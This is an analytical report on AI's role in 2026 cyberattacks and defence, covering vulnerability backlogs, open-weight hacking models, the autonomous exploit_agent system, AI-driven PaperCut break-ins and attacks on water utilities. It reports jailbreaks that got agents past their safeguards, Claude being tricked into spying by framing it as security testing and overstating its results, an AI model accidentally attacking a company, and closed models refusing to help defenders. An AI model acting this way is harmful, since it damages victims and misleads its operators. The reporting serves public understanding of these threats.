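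Claude also tends to overrate the severity of flaws. In one analysis quoted by VulnCheck, it rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. KIberblick, which runs a small scanning service, says that maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the 120 flaws it reported because it checks every flaw before sending it. KIberblick has an interest in saying so, but the explanation fits Anthropic's account of the bottleneck.

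Users still have to install a patch after it is released, and Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws does not show how many have done so. In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported a finding by the credit-rating company Moody's that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

The number of patches is growing quickly. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft bundles its fixes, so customers don't have to install each one separately, but a larger bundle contains more changes that could break something and gives attackers more to study.

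### How many flaws attackers use

By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been publicly recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), from the French technology site Clubic. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. VulnCheck's 9 November article gives a slightly lower total of 93,450 CVEs (entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws).

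Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws. Clubic reports that this share has stayed steady, but if the total number of recorded flaws doubles, the number exploited also doubles, to around 1,400. The true number could be higher, because VulnCheck can count only exploitation that someone has noticed, and attackers may not use a flaw until long after it becomes public.

Garrity traced 442 of the year's CVEs to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. He takes this as evidence that Anthropic overstated the danger. But Anthropic reports flaws privately and holds back the technical details until users have had time to update. If that process works, attackers should exploit few of the flaws. His figure is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if criminals had found the same flaws first.

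### Who gains, attackers or defenders

The backlog supports the National Academies' forecast that attackers will benefit first because repairs are slow. It grew even though some of the world's richest software companies were cooperating, the searching was free, and Anthropic often sent a suggested patch with its reports.

Optimists reply that defenders can search their own code before anyone else sees it and automate the repairs too. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in a 2025 contest. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, and the teams' AI systems found 54 and patched 43. This is strong evidence that AI can both find and repair flaws. But the teams did not have to persuade busy maintainers to accept their patches, or get them installed in places like hospitals, which must find a time to restart their computers.

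A company that controls both its code and its machines can avoid most of these delays. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). That is almost thirty times the number of patches it has obtained from open-source maintainers, though many of the internal issues may have been minor.

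Defenders can also remove or switch off parts of a program that outsiders can reach but few users need. This protects against flaws nobody has found yet. Anthropic had Claude look for opportunities to do this in 25 open-source projects, and Claude flagged 493 issues (Constantin, 2026, *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*). The security researcher Halvar Flake called this approach "the one thing that reliably works".

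Much of the disagreement depends on how often two people find the same flaw. A flaw can wait in Anthropic's queue for a year without much danger only if this is rare. Otherwise, every delay gives an attacker a chance to find it too. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 2026) says that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it.

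Anthropic is therefore shortening its disclosure deadlines. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and publishes it after an agreed period, even if there is still no patch. From January 2027, Anthropic will cut that period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The ledger partly supports its reasoning, since duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Garrity had predicted that others would find and fix the flaws while they waited. But some duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic's own models found twice, or old entries it had only just sorted.

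If a program contains only a limited number of serious flaws, defenders can eventually find nearly all of them, leaving little for attackers with the same tools. Curl is an encouraging example. It has been through years of audits and repeated searches with AI, and every vulnerability its maintainers had confirmed from Anthropic's recent reports was minor. But few programs have had as much attention, and programmers keep adding new code, which may bring new flaws.

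### Small organisations and old equipment

Even if defenders gain on average, some may lose. For example, a bank and a small-town water supplier might use the same flawed login program. The bank has a security team, a copy of its network to test updates on, and perhaps early access to the best models. It installs the patch overnight. The water supplier has one technician, who also looks after the pumps and fears an update will stop them. AI has helped the bank but left the water supplier worse off, because more people can now exploit the flaw during the weeks before the supplier updates.

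Old equipment, like the Windows XP machines in English hospitals, has a worse problem because it may never be patched. AI makes flaws in such equipment easier to find, but the owner can still only replace it or disconnect it from the network, and both cost money.

Anthropic accepts that flaws in critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update cannot always be fixed in 30 or 45 days, and says it will agree a separate timetable with the vendor. This is sensible, but it gives attackers longer to find the flaw for themselves. Publishing on time would be worse for owners who cannot install the patch, because it would give attackers the details, so a company's disclosure policy can't avoid both risks.

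When small organisations rent their software as an online service, the provider installs the patches, so even a two-person charity benefits from a large company's security team. This doesn't help much with equipment such as pump controllers. The services the ICRC worries about most, such as water, power and hospitals, use a lot of this equipment.

### How long restricted access lasts

Restricting a model keeps it away from attackers and gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. Both benefits shrink once an open-weight model is about as capable.

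Open-weight models catch up with closed ones quickly. AISI found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation likewise judged that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, was similar to Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon an open model would match the bigger jump made by Mythos Preview.

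It took less than five months, at least in exploit writing. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company was worried enough about the model's hacking ability to delay releasing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It then published the weights for anyone to download. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

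Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3 in September. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that, given known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, the model built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded. One researcher also left GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

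GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that did not work on Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous, but the weakness is not surprising. AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of earlier open models, and anyone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing.

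The head start was useful, but it ended before maintainers had repaired most of the flaws in open-source software. In November, two months after GLM-5.3's weights came out, they had patched only an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported. A longer restriction might have helped, but Anthropic could not impose one on Z.ai. A few months help a company that can repair its own products quickly much more than they help a volunteer with a hundred unread reports. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, therefore went too far in arguing in June that progress in open models made the debate over restricting Mythos pointless.

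Restrictions also hinder defenders. After an OpenAI model accidentally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, closed models refused to help with the defence. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 instead, according to *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. A request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker, so an AI developer has to check who is asking. Large firms can pass such checks more easily than small ones, which may have nobody free to apply. Open models are available to firms of any size, but also to attackers.

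So far there is little public evidence that GLM-5.3 has made attacks worse. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who had seen no serious attack publicly tied to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of such attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time for an attack to be planned, carried out and discovered. Z.ai also cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, so investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

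## The attack system Google found in November 2026

On 16 November 2026 Google reported that attackers had used a system of AI agents called exploit_agent to turn newly published patches into exploits and launch them without human involvement. The report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group, which studies hackers, and Mandiant, a Google unit that investigates break-ins for clients. This case involved real victims, unlike AISI's tests of Mythos Preview.

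### What was on the server

Google's evidence came from a staging server that the operator had left exposed. Attackers use such machines to store their tools and the data they steal. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that exploit_agent used several AI models, including leading commercial ones. Its agents monitored popular web applications, the programs behind many websites. When a developer released a patch, the agents worked out which flaw it fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it.

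The server also held data stolen from victims, and scripts for guessing passwords and keeping hidden access to a website. Another script removed hidden access left by rival attackers, which suggests the attacker was a criminal competing with others for the same websites. The stolen data pointed to an interest in French media, entertainment and education sites.

Some comments in the system's files were in Russian. One labelled the place for access keys, the codes that let a program use a commercial AI model, as "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". It included an instruction to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat", according to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. That sounds like a note from an AI coding assistant to its user, so an AI model may have written part of exploit_agent. The word "pilot" suggests this was a trial.

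The comments are evidence that the developer or operator speaks Russian, though comments are easy to fake. They don't show where that person lives or who pays them, and Google did not name a group or a state.

It is also unclear how much of the attack was automated. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an operation with no human involved at any stage, but the sentence it quotes from Google covers only finding and exploiting flaws. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, similarly called the attack the first case her team had identified in which attackers used AI models to find a flaw, write the exploit and get into organisations with it. A person may still have chosen the victims and started the scripts for the later stages.

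The stolen data proves that someone broke into the victims' systems, but some of it may have come from ordinary password guessing. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more careful than Vanderlee and described a system set up to make an "attempted break-in". Otto doesn't say how many victims there were or what share of the exploits worked. Without those figures, exploit_agent could be anything from a clumsy experiment to a serious threat.

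Many of its exploits may have failed. On 21 October developers released patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Hundreds of supposed exploits, probably written by AI, appeared within days, but most did not work. Defenders waste time checking each one, but failures matter less to an attacker whose system can test its own exploits and try again.

### Why a patch helps attackers

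A patch has to change the faulty part of a program, so it shows where the flaw was. Suppose the login program from the earlier example lets people reset a password without checking who they are, and the patch adds the missing check. Even if the maker's announcement is vague, anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see the added check and guess what was possible without it.

Attackers have long done this by hand, but it takes a specialist, who can study only a few programs at a time. A system like exploit_agent can monitor many programs continuously. Google believes attackers may find this more efficient than using AI to hunt for zero-days, because a patch leaves them much less code to search. But an n-day exploit loses value as people update, so speed is especially useful to attackers.

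Costello said a patch "only protects you once you've installed it." When attackers speed up, how much longer an owner is exposed depends on how quickly that owner updates. Suppose attackers used to need two weeks to write an exploit and now need one day. An owner who updates after ten days used to be safe and is now exposed for nine days. An owner who takes 90 days, roughly the typical time Moody's found for exploited flaws, was already exposed for 76 days and is now exposed for 89.

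Faster exploits therefore make the biggest difference to owners who are fairly careful. The slowest owners were already exposed for most of that time, and their bigger problem is that AI lets more people attack them. Both groups will come under more pressure as maintainers work through the backlog of unrepaired flaws, because each patch they release gives attackers another clue.

Mandiant measures the average time between a patch and the first known attack on the flaw. *Google Cloud issues guardrails for AI vulnerability agents* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that this average had fallen to minus seven days by July 2026. It is negative because it includes attacks on zero-days, which are flaws exploited before a patch exists. For example, if attackers exploit one flaw 24 days before its patch and another ten days after, the average is minus seven. The figure is good evidence that attackers often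 use zero-days, but it does not show how long owners have to install a typical patch.

Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers used in August 2026, up from a monthly average of 11 earlier in the year and eight in 2025. August may have been an unusual month, and the count does not show whether AI found the flaws. Defenders have also been searching harder, so they may be noticing attacks they would once have missed.

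### The PaperCut attacks

PaperCut is an Australian company whose software manages printers for schools, offices and other organisations. In late August 2026 attackers combined two zero-days in the software to break into customers' servers. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers, including some at the company Huntress, had used AI models to write working exploits. Attackers with similar models could presumably have worked just as fast.

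A much larger campaign began four days after disclosure. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, counted 440 compromised PaperCut servers in 48 countries (*Agents Gone Wild*). The attacker got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The servers belonged to 395 organisations (Markovic, 2026, *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*). The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, and nearly half the servers had ties to education (Ticong, 2026, *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries*).

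AI models tested the known flaws and compiled lists of targets, and they probably wrote the exploits too. In one organisation, the attacker took control of the whole Windows network within minutes of first getting in. The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) describes the attacker as a suspected Russian speaker. That is weak evidence of a link to exploit_agent, since many criminal hackers speak Russian.

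The campaign was much smaller and slower than WannaCry, which infected roughly nine computers a second without any AI. But WannaCry's creators released it almost two months after the patch, even though they were using a leaked exploit, while the PaperCut attacker needed only four days. WannaCry also did much the same thing on every computer it infected, whereas an AI agent can change its approach based on what it finds inside a network.

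An earlier attack on the same company's software gives a rough idea of what AI changed. According to a May 2023 advisory from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, attackers began exploiting another PaperCut flaw in mid-April that year, about five weeks after the patch. So attackers could already break into print servers in large numbers without agents like these, but they started later. The comparison is imperfect because attackers had a working exploit for the 2026 flaws before they became public, so the four-day figure may partly reflect that head start.

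GreyNoise's figures also measure break-ins, whether or not they lead to serious harm. A school where the attacker entered a print server and then ignored it counts the same as one that lost its pupils' records.

A later campaign reached more servers but took longer. SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026), published on 27 November, describes an AI agent that took over 1,093 servers in four weeks and broke into public bodies. The servers ran Metabase, a program for analysing an organisation's data. The attacker had "jailbroken" the agent, meaning they had got it to ignore its safeguards.

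### A year of reports

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got Claude to do this by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each operation. The group got into only a few of its targets. Claude sometimes overstated its results, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so people had to check its output.

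Google's reports from the same period were much less dramatic. In November 2025, Google described malware that consults an AI model while it runs as "still nascent". In February 2026, it wrote that attackers were "beginning to show interest" in using AI agents to develop malware and other tools, although Anthropic had already described agents doing most of a spying operation. The two companies probably saw different attackers. Anthropic can examine how people use Claude, while Google sees misuse of Gemini and the break-ins that Mandiant investigates.

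In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. The attackers had planned to use it widely. *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says Google "may have prevented" this by discovering the exploit first.

By September Google had also found attackers who used AI agents to break into a cloud service, then plan, build and run a campaign to steal large numbers of login details, all in under six hours. "We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity," Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. But at that point, two months before it reported exploit_agent, Google still had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets.

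These are the dates of Google's discoveries, and attackers may have started earlier. Someone could have been running exploit_agent for months before Google found the server. So the change between September and November is weak evidence that attackers advanced suddenly that autumn. The change over the whole year is more convincing because AI models became much better at writing exploits in the same period.

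Most known attackers still use AI for parts of an operation and direct the rest themselves. On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free AI tool meant for testing an organisation's own security. Since at least August, attackers had used it against organisations in finance, government, defence, health care, energy and other sectors. Google saw attackers use similar tools during a break-in at an American aerospace organisation and in searches for flaws at organisations in Asia. It also found a group linked to China building its own automated system, probably for spying.

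### Who reports the attacks, and which ones they miss

Google, GreyNoise and SOCRadar all sell security products, so they benefit when people worry about AI attacks. On the day Google reported exploit_agent, it also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes its AI Threat Defense product. This commercial interest is a reason to be sceptical of words like "first" and of Vanderlee's phrase "critical inflection point". It is a weaker reason to doubt that the server existed or that the PaperCut attacks happened, since several companies investigated those. The FBI sells no products, and its warning supports the general trend but not Google's specific claims about exploit_agent.

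AI companies have mixed incentives when they report misuse of their models. Anthropic's 2025 report made Claude look powerful, but it also showed that spies had got past Claude's safeguards. Google's November report describes a contractor using Gemini to help build a system for running more than 100,000 social media accounts. If the companies were only advertising, they would probably have left these incidents out.

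Undetected attacks are a larger gap in the evidence. Google could study exploit_agent because the operator left a server exposed, and a more careful operator's system might never appear in such a report. Google also notes that autonomous attack tools "trade stealth for velocity", meaning they leave unusual traffic and traces of code that make them easier to catch. The known cases are therefore likely to include too many careless attackers and too few skilled spies. Costello thinks well-funded state hackers still have an edge in long, targeted operations, which are the attacks defenders are most likely to miss.

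The noise could also lead investigators to overestimate AI's contribution. If an attacker uses AI-written code for a job that an ordinary script could have done, the traces look like an AI attack even though AI made little difference.

The noise helps defenders only if they can respond before the damage is done, so Google is only partly right to present it as good news. When an attacker can enter 11 organisations in 26 seconds, a bank with automatic defences may block the attack, but staff at a school with one part-time technician probably won't read the alert until the next morning. Google also expects the tools to become stealthier as the models improve.

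### Opportunistic attacks on a large scale

Neither exploit_agent nor the PaperCut campaign has any known connection to a war, so the legal term "indiscriminate attack" does not apply to them. The PaperCut campaign looks opportunistic. In their 2023 advisory, the FBI and CISA estimated that educational institutions ran about 68 percent of the American PaperCut servers reachable from the internet. An attacker who broke into any server they could reach would therefore hit many schools without singling them out.

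The French victims of exploit_agent are harder to explain. The operator may have chosen French websites or attacked a program that happens to be popular in France. Google's report named no state, so it gave the French government nobody to accuse and little reason for a confrontation.

Both attacks were easier to control than the worms of 2017. Neither exploit_agent nor the PaperCut agents are known to have copied themselves from victim to victim, so their operators could presumably have stopped them by shutting down their own servers.

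But an attacker can control a system like this and still fail to aim it at a lawful target. Suppose Norland's cyber unit orders a version of exploit_agent to break into every unpatched server in Sudland and wipe it. The system enters only those servers, and the unit can switch it off at any time. It still wipes the servers of schools and clinics along with those of barracks, because the unit never told it to distinguish between them.

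The unit could instead tell the system to identify each server's owner and attack only military servers. The PaperCut agents compiled lists of targets, and similar agents could remove hospitals from a list. They would make mistakes, since it is often hard to tell from outside who uses a server, but a careful army might still do less harm with such a tool than without it.

When each break-in took an expert several days, attackers had to decide which targets were worth the effort, which encouraged some of this care. If an AI system can attempt thousands of break-ins with little human effort, attacking everything may be easier than choosing. This is a stronger reason for the ICRC's concern than the number of victims so far, especially where the attackers are civilian hackers with no commander or lawyer to make them choose.

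## The attacks on water systems in 2026

During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, hackers tampered with industrial controllers at water suppliers in at least 12 American states. Some towns lost water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water. These attacks are closer to what the ICRC fears than the PaperCut and exploit_agent break-ins, which had no known connection to a war and no reported physical effects. But the best evidence of AI use comes from a separate US government warning about a different make of controller, and that warning described preparations rather than damage.

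### The April advisory

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. On 7 April the FBI, CISA and five other American agencies reported in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that a group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting programmable logic controllers at local governments, water suppliers and energy companies since at least March. In a few cases this interrupted the victims' work and cost them money.

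The attackers reached controllers that their owners had left open to the internet, then changed the controllers' programs or the readings on staff screens. On 22 July the agencies added that, at one victim, the attackers had kept the equipment running but overridden the instructions that held it within safe limits. They had also disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so machinery could become dangerous without anyone noticing. The agencies did not report any resulting accident.

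The agencies concluded that the group wanted to cause disruption inside the United States, probably in response to the war. But the FBI traced some of the internet addresses the group used in 2026 back to January 2025, more than a year before the air strikes, and Iranian hackers had attacked such equipment even earlier. From November 2023 a group called CyberAv3ngers, which the agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, compromised at least 75 American devices, including some at water suppliers. AI models could not yet complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises at the time, so attackers evidently did not need models that capable to disrupt a controller.

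### The July attacks

In late July attackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. One was in Plymouth, according to *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (McLaughlin, 2026). On 30 July the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates drinking water, published *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). By then utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, all since 27 July. The number soon rose to at least 12, sources told CBS News (*At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*).

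CISA gave the first federal count in late August, reporting that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-connected systems in the water sector during July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) calls these systems utilities in its headline, but one utility can own several systems. The count also includes every targeted system, whether or not attackers disrupted it. The number of utilities that were harmed was therefore probably lower.

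The attackers changed passwords and network settings, which locked staff out of their own controllers. The effect depended on what each controller did. If a controller only reports how full a town's water tower is, staff who lose contact with it can send someone to look. Other controllers start a pump when the tower runs low and stop it when the tower is full. If one of these fails, the tower may drain and the pressure in the pipes may fall, or the pump may keep running until the tower overflows. Utilities reported both loss of pressure and flooding to the FBI.

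Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so a utility may tell people to boil their water before it knows whether the water is contaminated. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) describes the July notices as precautionary. CISA (2026) reported that some utilities had to run their equipment by hand for a sustained period. Cybersecurity Dive reported in September that some utilities briefly stopped supplying water or dealt with sewage floods. The federal warnings mention no illness or confirmed contamination.

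Manual operation helped keep the harm small. The FBI and EPA listed the ability to switch to it among the factors that determined how badly a utility suffered. The attackers may also have held back. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* links to a report that a Tehran-backed group broke into California Water Service and claimed it "chose not to disrupt water access". This is weak evidence of restraint, because hackers have reasons to exaggerate what they could have done. At least one victim of the July attacks found altered programs on controllers at several sites, so the attackers sometimes did more than lock people out.

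### The British power plant

On 22 August the Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. A government spokesperson confirmed an incident at "a small-scale energy generator" but said the wider energy system was never at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had apparently received no reports of outages from regulated power station operators, which fits the government's description of a small plant.

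The BBC, the Guardian and the Financial Times also ran the story, but SecurityWeek notes that they relied largely on the Telegraph, so they add little independent confirmation. SecurityWeek also points out that the shutdown of a major plant would have been obvious at once, but the public did not learn of this one for about a month. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that nobody had disclosed what type of plant it was or which devices the hackers had reached.

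No homes are known to have lost electricity. A national grid can make up for the loss of one small plant with power from others, but a town with a single water supplier has no such backup. This partly explains why simple lockouts in Minnesota affected the public more than a four-day shutdown in Britain did.

### Who was responsible

The evidence against Iran is strongest for the spring campaign, which seven agencies publicly blamed on an Iran-affiliated group. There is less public evidence that Iran was behind the July attacks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*, reports that an industry memo mentioned Iran but contained no direct evidence linking it to the Minnesota attacks. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems* notes that other outlets quoted officials who believed Iran was responsible, while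 federal and state investigators were still examining the incidents.

By 19 August, CyberScoop had reported in *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn* that the US government had blamed Iran. But CISA did not name an attacker when it published its count a week later. The Register reported that a single Iranian state group was probably responsible and was testing for a larger campaign, but TechRadar treated this as speculation. The US Department of Justice charged 17 Iranians on 18 August, but it accused them of stealing data for the Revolutionary Guard, so the charges are poor evidence about who locked the pumps.

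A private company has since made a firmer connection. In December, Cybersecurity Dive's *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (2026) described a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks on a new CyberAv3ngers campaign against water and energy companies in the United States and Britain. The article identifies the group as the hackers behind the earlier attacks on American water utilities. Palo Alto Networks found that the group had moved from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging computers used for safety. That would be a serious change, because safety systems are meant to prevent accidents when other protections fail. The sabotage also resembles the disabling of alarms that the agencies described in July. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits when utilities worry about them.

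Mueller had "medium confidence" that the same attackers were responsible in Britain as in the United States. Britain had allowed American forces to launch what it called defensive operations from British bases, so Iran had a motive. The British government did not name an attacker in its statement on the plant.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, treats the water attacks as Iranian and calls them "opportunistic disruption". CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* argues that a country at war needs quick operations more than elaborate ones that take years to prepare. Russia took a similar approach in Ukraine, using the same destructive malware against many targets. Since February, Iranian hackers have also attacked a county government in Indiana and the fuel tanks of petrol stations.

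How the victims' equipment was set up supports this reading. The security company Forescout found 22 Rockwell controllers open to the internet in cities that the attacks had hit, and 19 of them used the same mobile network, according to The Hacker News' *Over 4,400 Rockwell PLCs Exposed Online, 22 Found in Water Attack Cities* (2026). The FBI and EPA also noticed that outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which could let an attacker use the same method against many utilities. Minnesota may therefore have suffered so badly because its towns shared a contractor or a type of modem, whether or not the attackers meant to target the state. Forescout could not confirm that anyone had compromised the controllers it found, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

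Unlike the criminals who attacked PaperCut servers, a state that picks easy targets in wartime must also follow the law of war, which gives water supplies special protection. Such attacks may widen a war, depending on how the other side responds.

### Why industrial equipment is hard to protect

Offices typically replace their computers every few years and can restart them at night. Operational technology often stays in use much longer because it still does its one job well. Eventually the manufacturer stops writing patches for it, and the FBI and EPA warn that attackers routinely target such equipment. A utility that replaces a controller also has to test the new one with the old pumps.

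Even when the manufacturer still supports a controller, the operator has to find another way to run the pump during each update. A large plant may have a spare pump or a planned maintenance day, but a small one may have neither.

Industrial equipment can also malfunction when it receives unexpected messages. Sabin (2026) explains in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that even an unsuccessful attack could interrupt an essential service. A failed attempt to break into a controller might crash it, while a web server may only log the attempt. The same problem makes defenders cautious about testing their own equipment, so they may know less about its weaknesses.

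The July attacks apparently did not depend on unpatched flaws, so these difficulties do not explain them. Forescout judged that attackers could have caused the reported effects without an exploit, because they could already reach the controllers and change their settings. Most of the systems CISA counted had a controller connected directly to a cellular modem. The modem lets a technician check a distant pump without driving there, but it also lets strangers try to connect. CISA's advice to replace default passwords suggests that some utilities had never set their own. In early August, Forescout counted 4,407 Rockwell controllers open to the internet worldwide, including 2,844 in the United States.

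Sometimes the owner does not know about the connection. CISA warned that equipment suppliers and contractors may have installed unrecorded modems, and that even utilities with good security should check for them. A water company could patch every computer on its list and still have an exposed controller in a pumping station.

Utilities can guard against this kind of attack fairly cheaply by disconnecting the controller from the internet, setting a password, and having technicians connect through a protected gateway. This is much easier than repairing thousands of software flaws, but it has to be done at tens of thousands of utilities. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), an opinion piece by Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky, puts the share of American water systems without basic security at about 80 percent. About 45,000 systems serve 3,300 people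 or fewer, and many of them have neither the money nor the staff to do better.

The EPA tried in 2023 to require more, but withdrew its policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. A Senate bill would set security standards and spend $600 million a year on them. That would average about $12,000 a year for each of the roughly 50,000 systems, which might pay for a gateway and a contractor's visit but not a full-time security expert. The White House has started a pilot programme in Texas in which security companies look for weaknesses at no cost to the utilities.

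### What AI contributed

On 19 August the NSA, CISA, the FBI and two other agencies reported in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers had used AI to write short programs for breaking into Siemens controllers in the United States, and had disguised them as ordinary monitoring tools. The attackers looked for controllers that were open to the internet and had old software or weak protection, such as default passwords. The main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

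The agencies believe the attackers were probably scouting and testing their tools so they could cause disruption later. The attackers copied data from controllers and changed some of it, which might have been a test or a preparation for sabotage. The agencies listed many possible consequences, including accidents and damaged equipment, but did not report that any had happened.

Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, said the advisory was the first from CISA he had seen that described AI scripts aimed at operational technology. He also noticed that the recommended defences were all traditional, according to CyberScoop. Recommending these is reasonable, since the AI was helping attackers exploit known weaknesses.

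The agencies state as fact that AI wrote the scripts, but they do not explain how they could tell. Their claim that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time such work takes is a judgement, and they give no figures to support it, though it is plausible. Mueller told Sabin that attackers once might have had to buy a controller or study its technical manuals before they could attack it. An AI model can answer many of the same questions in minutes.

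AI is harder to connect to the July attacks. The FBI had seen the July lockouts only on Rockwell controllers, and the AI scripts were for Siemens ones, so Sabin is probably mistaken in describing the scripts as aimed at a device that had "played a key role" in the water attacks. The two campaigns could still be related, because the Iranian group in the April advisory had also attacked Siemens controllers. But the August advisory does not name a group, as Greig (2026) notes in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*.

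CISA, the FBI and the EPA did not mention AI in their July warnings. The attackers could have used AI to learn about the controllers or to sort a list of targets, which would leave no trace at the water company. But they did not need it, since CyberAv3ngers had disrupted similar equipment in 2023. There is no good reason to count the July attacks as evidence of what AI can do.

A break-in at a city water utility in Mexico provides more direct evidence. The industrial security company Dragos investigated it and calls it the first documented AI-assisted attack on operational technology. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* reports that an AI identified, assessed and targeted the utility's industrial control systems without a person directing each step. This does not mean that the AI gained control of them, and Dragos sells protection for such systems.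 But the case suggests that an AI agent inside a utility's office network may look for a route to the pumps even if the attacker knows little about them.

Attackers' lack of knowledge about machinery may be the main limit on damage at present. The security company Kaspersky reviewed about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, and few of them reached the machinery. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) concludes that the important difference among those few was whether the attacker understood the equipment well enough to break it. One attacker who apparently had that understanding destroyed the compressors of an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system.

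If AI can supply that knowledge, it could do more harm that way than by writing scripts for controllers that anyone can already reach. Brian Proctor, the chief executive of the security company Frenos, thinks much of the work is done once attackers have scouted a plant. "The second half is cheap," he told Greig. Kaspersky's cases suggest he is too pessimistic. Data copied from a controller may show that a number usually stays between 40 and 60, but not whether it is a temperature or a tank level, or what else in the plant would prevent an accident. An AI model might guess correctly, but even a wrong guess could cause damage.

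### Two tests of AI against industrial systems

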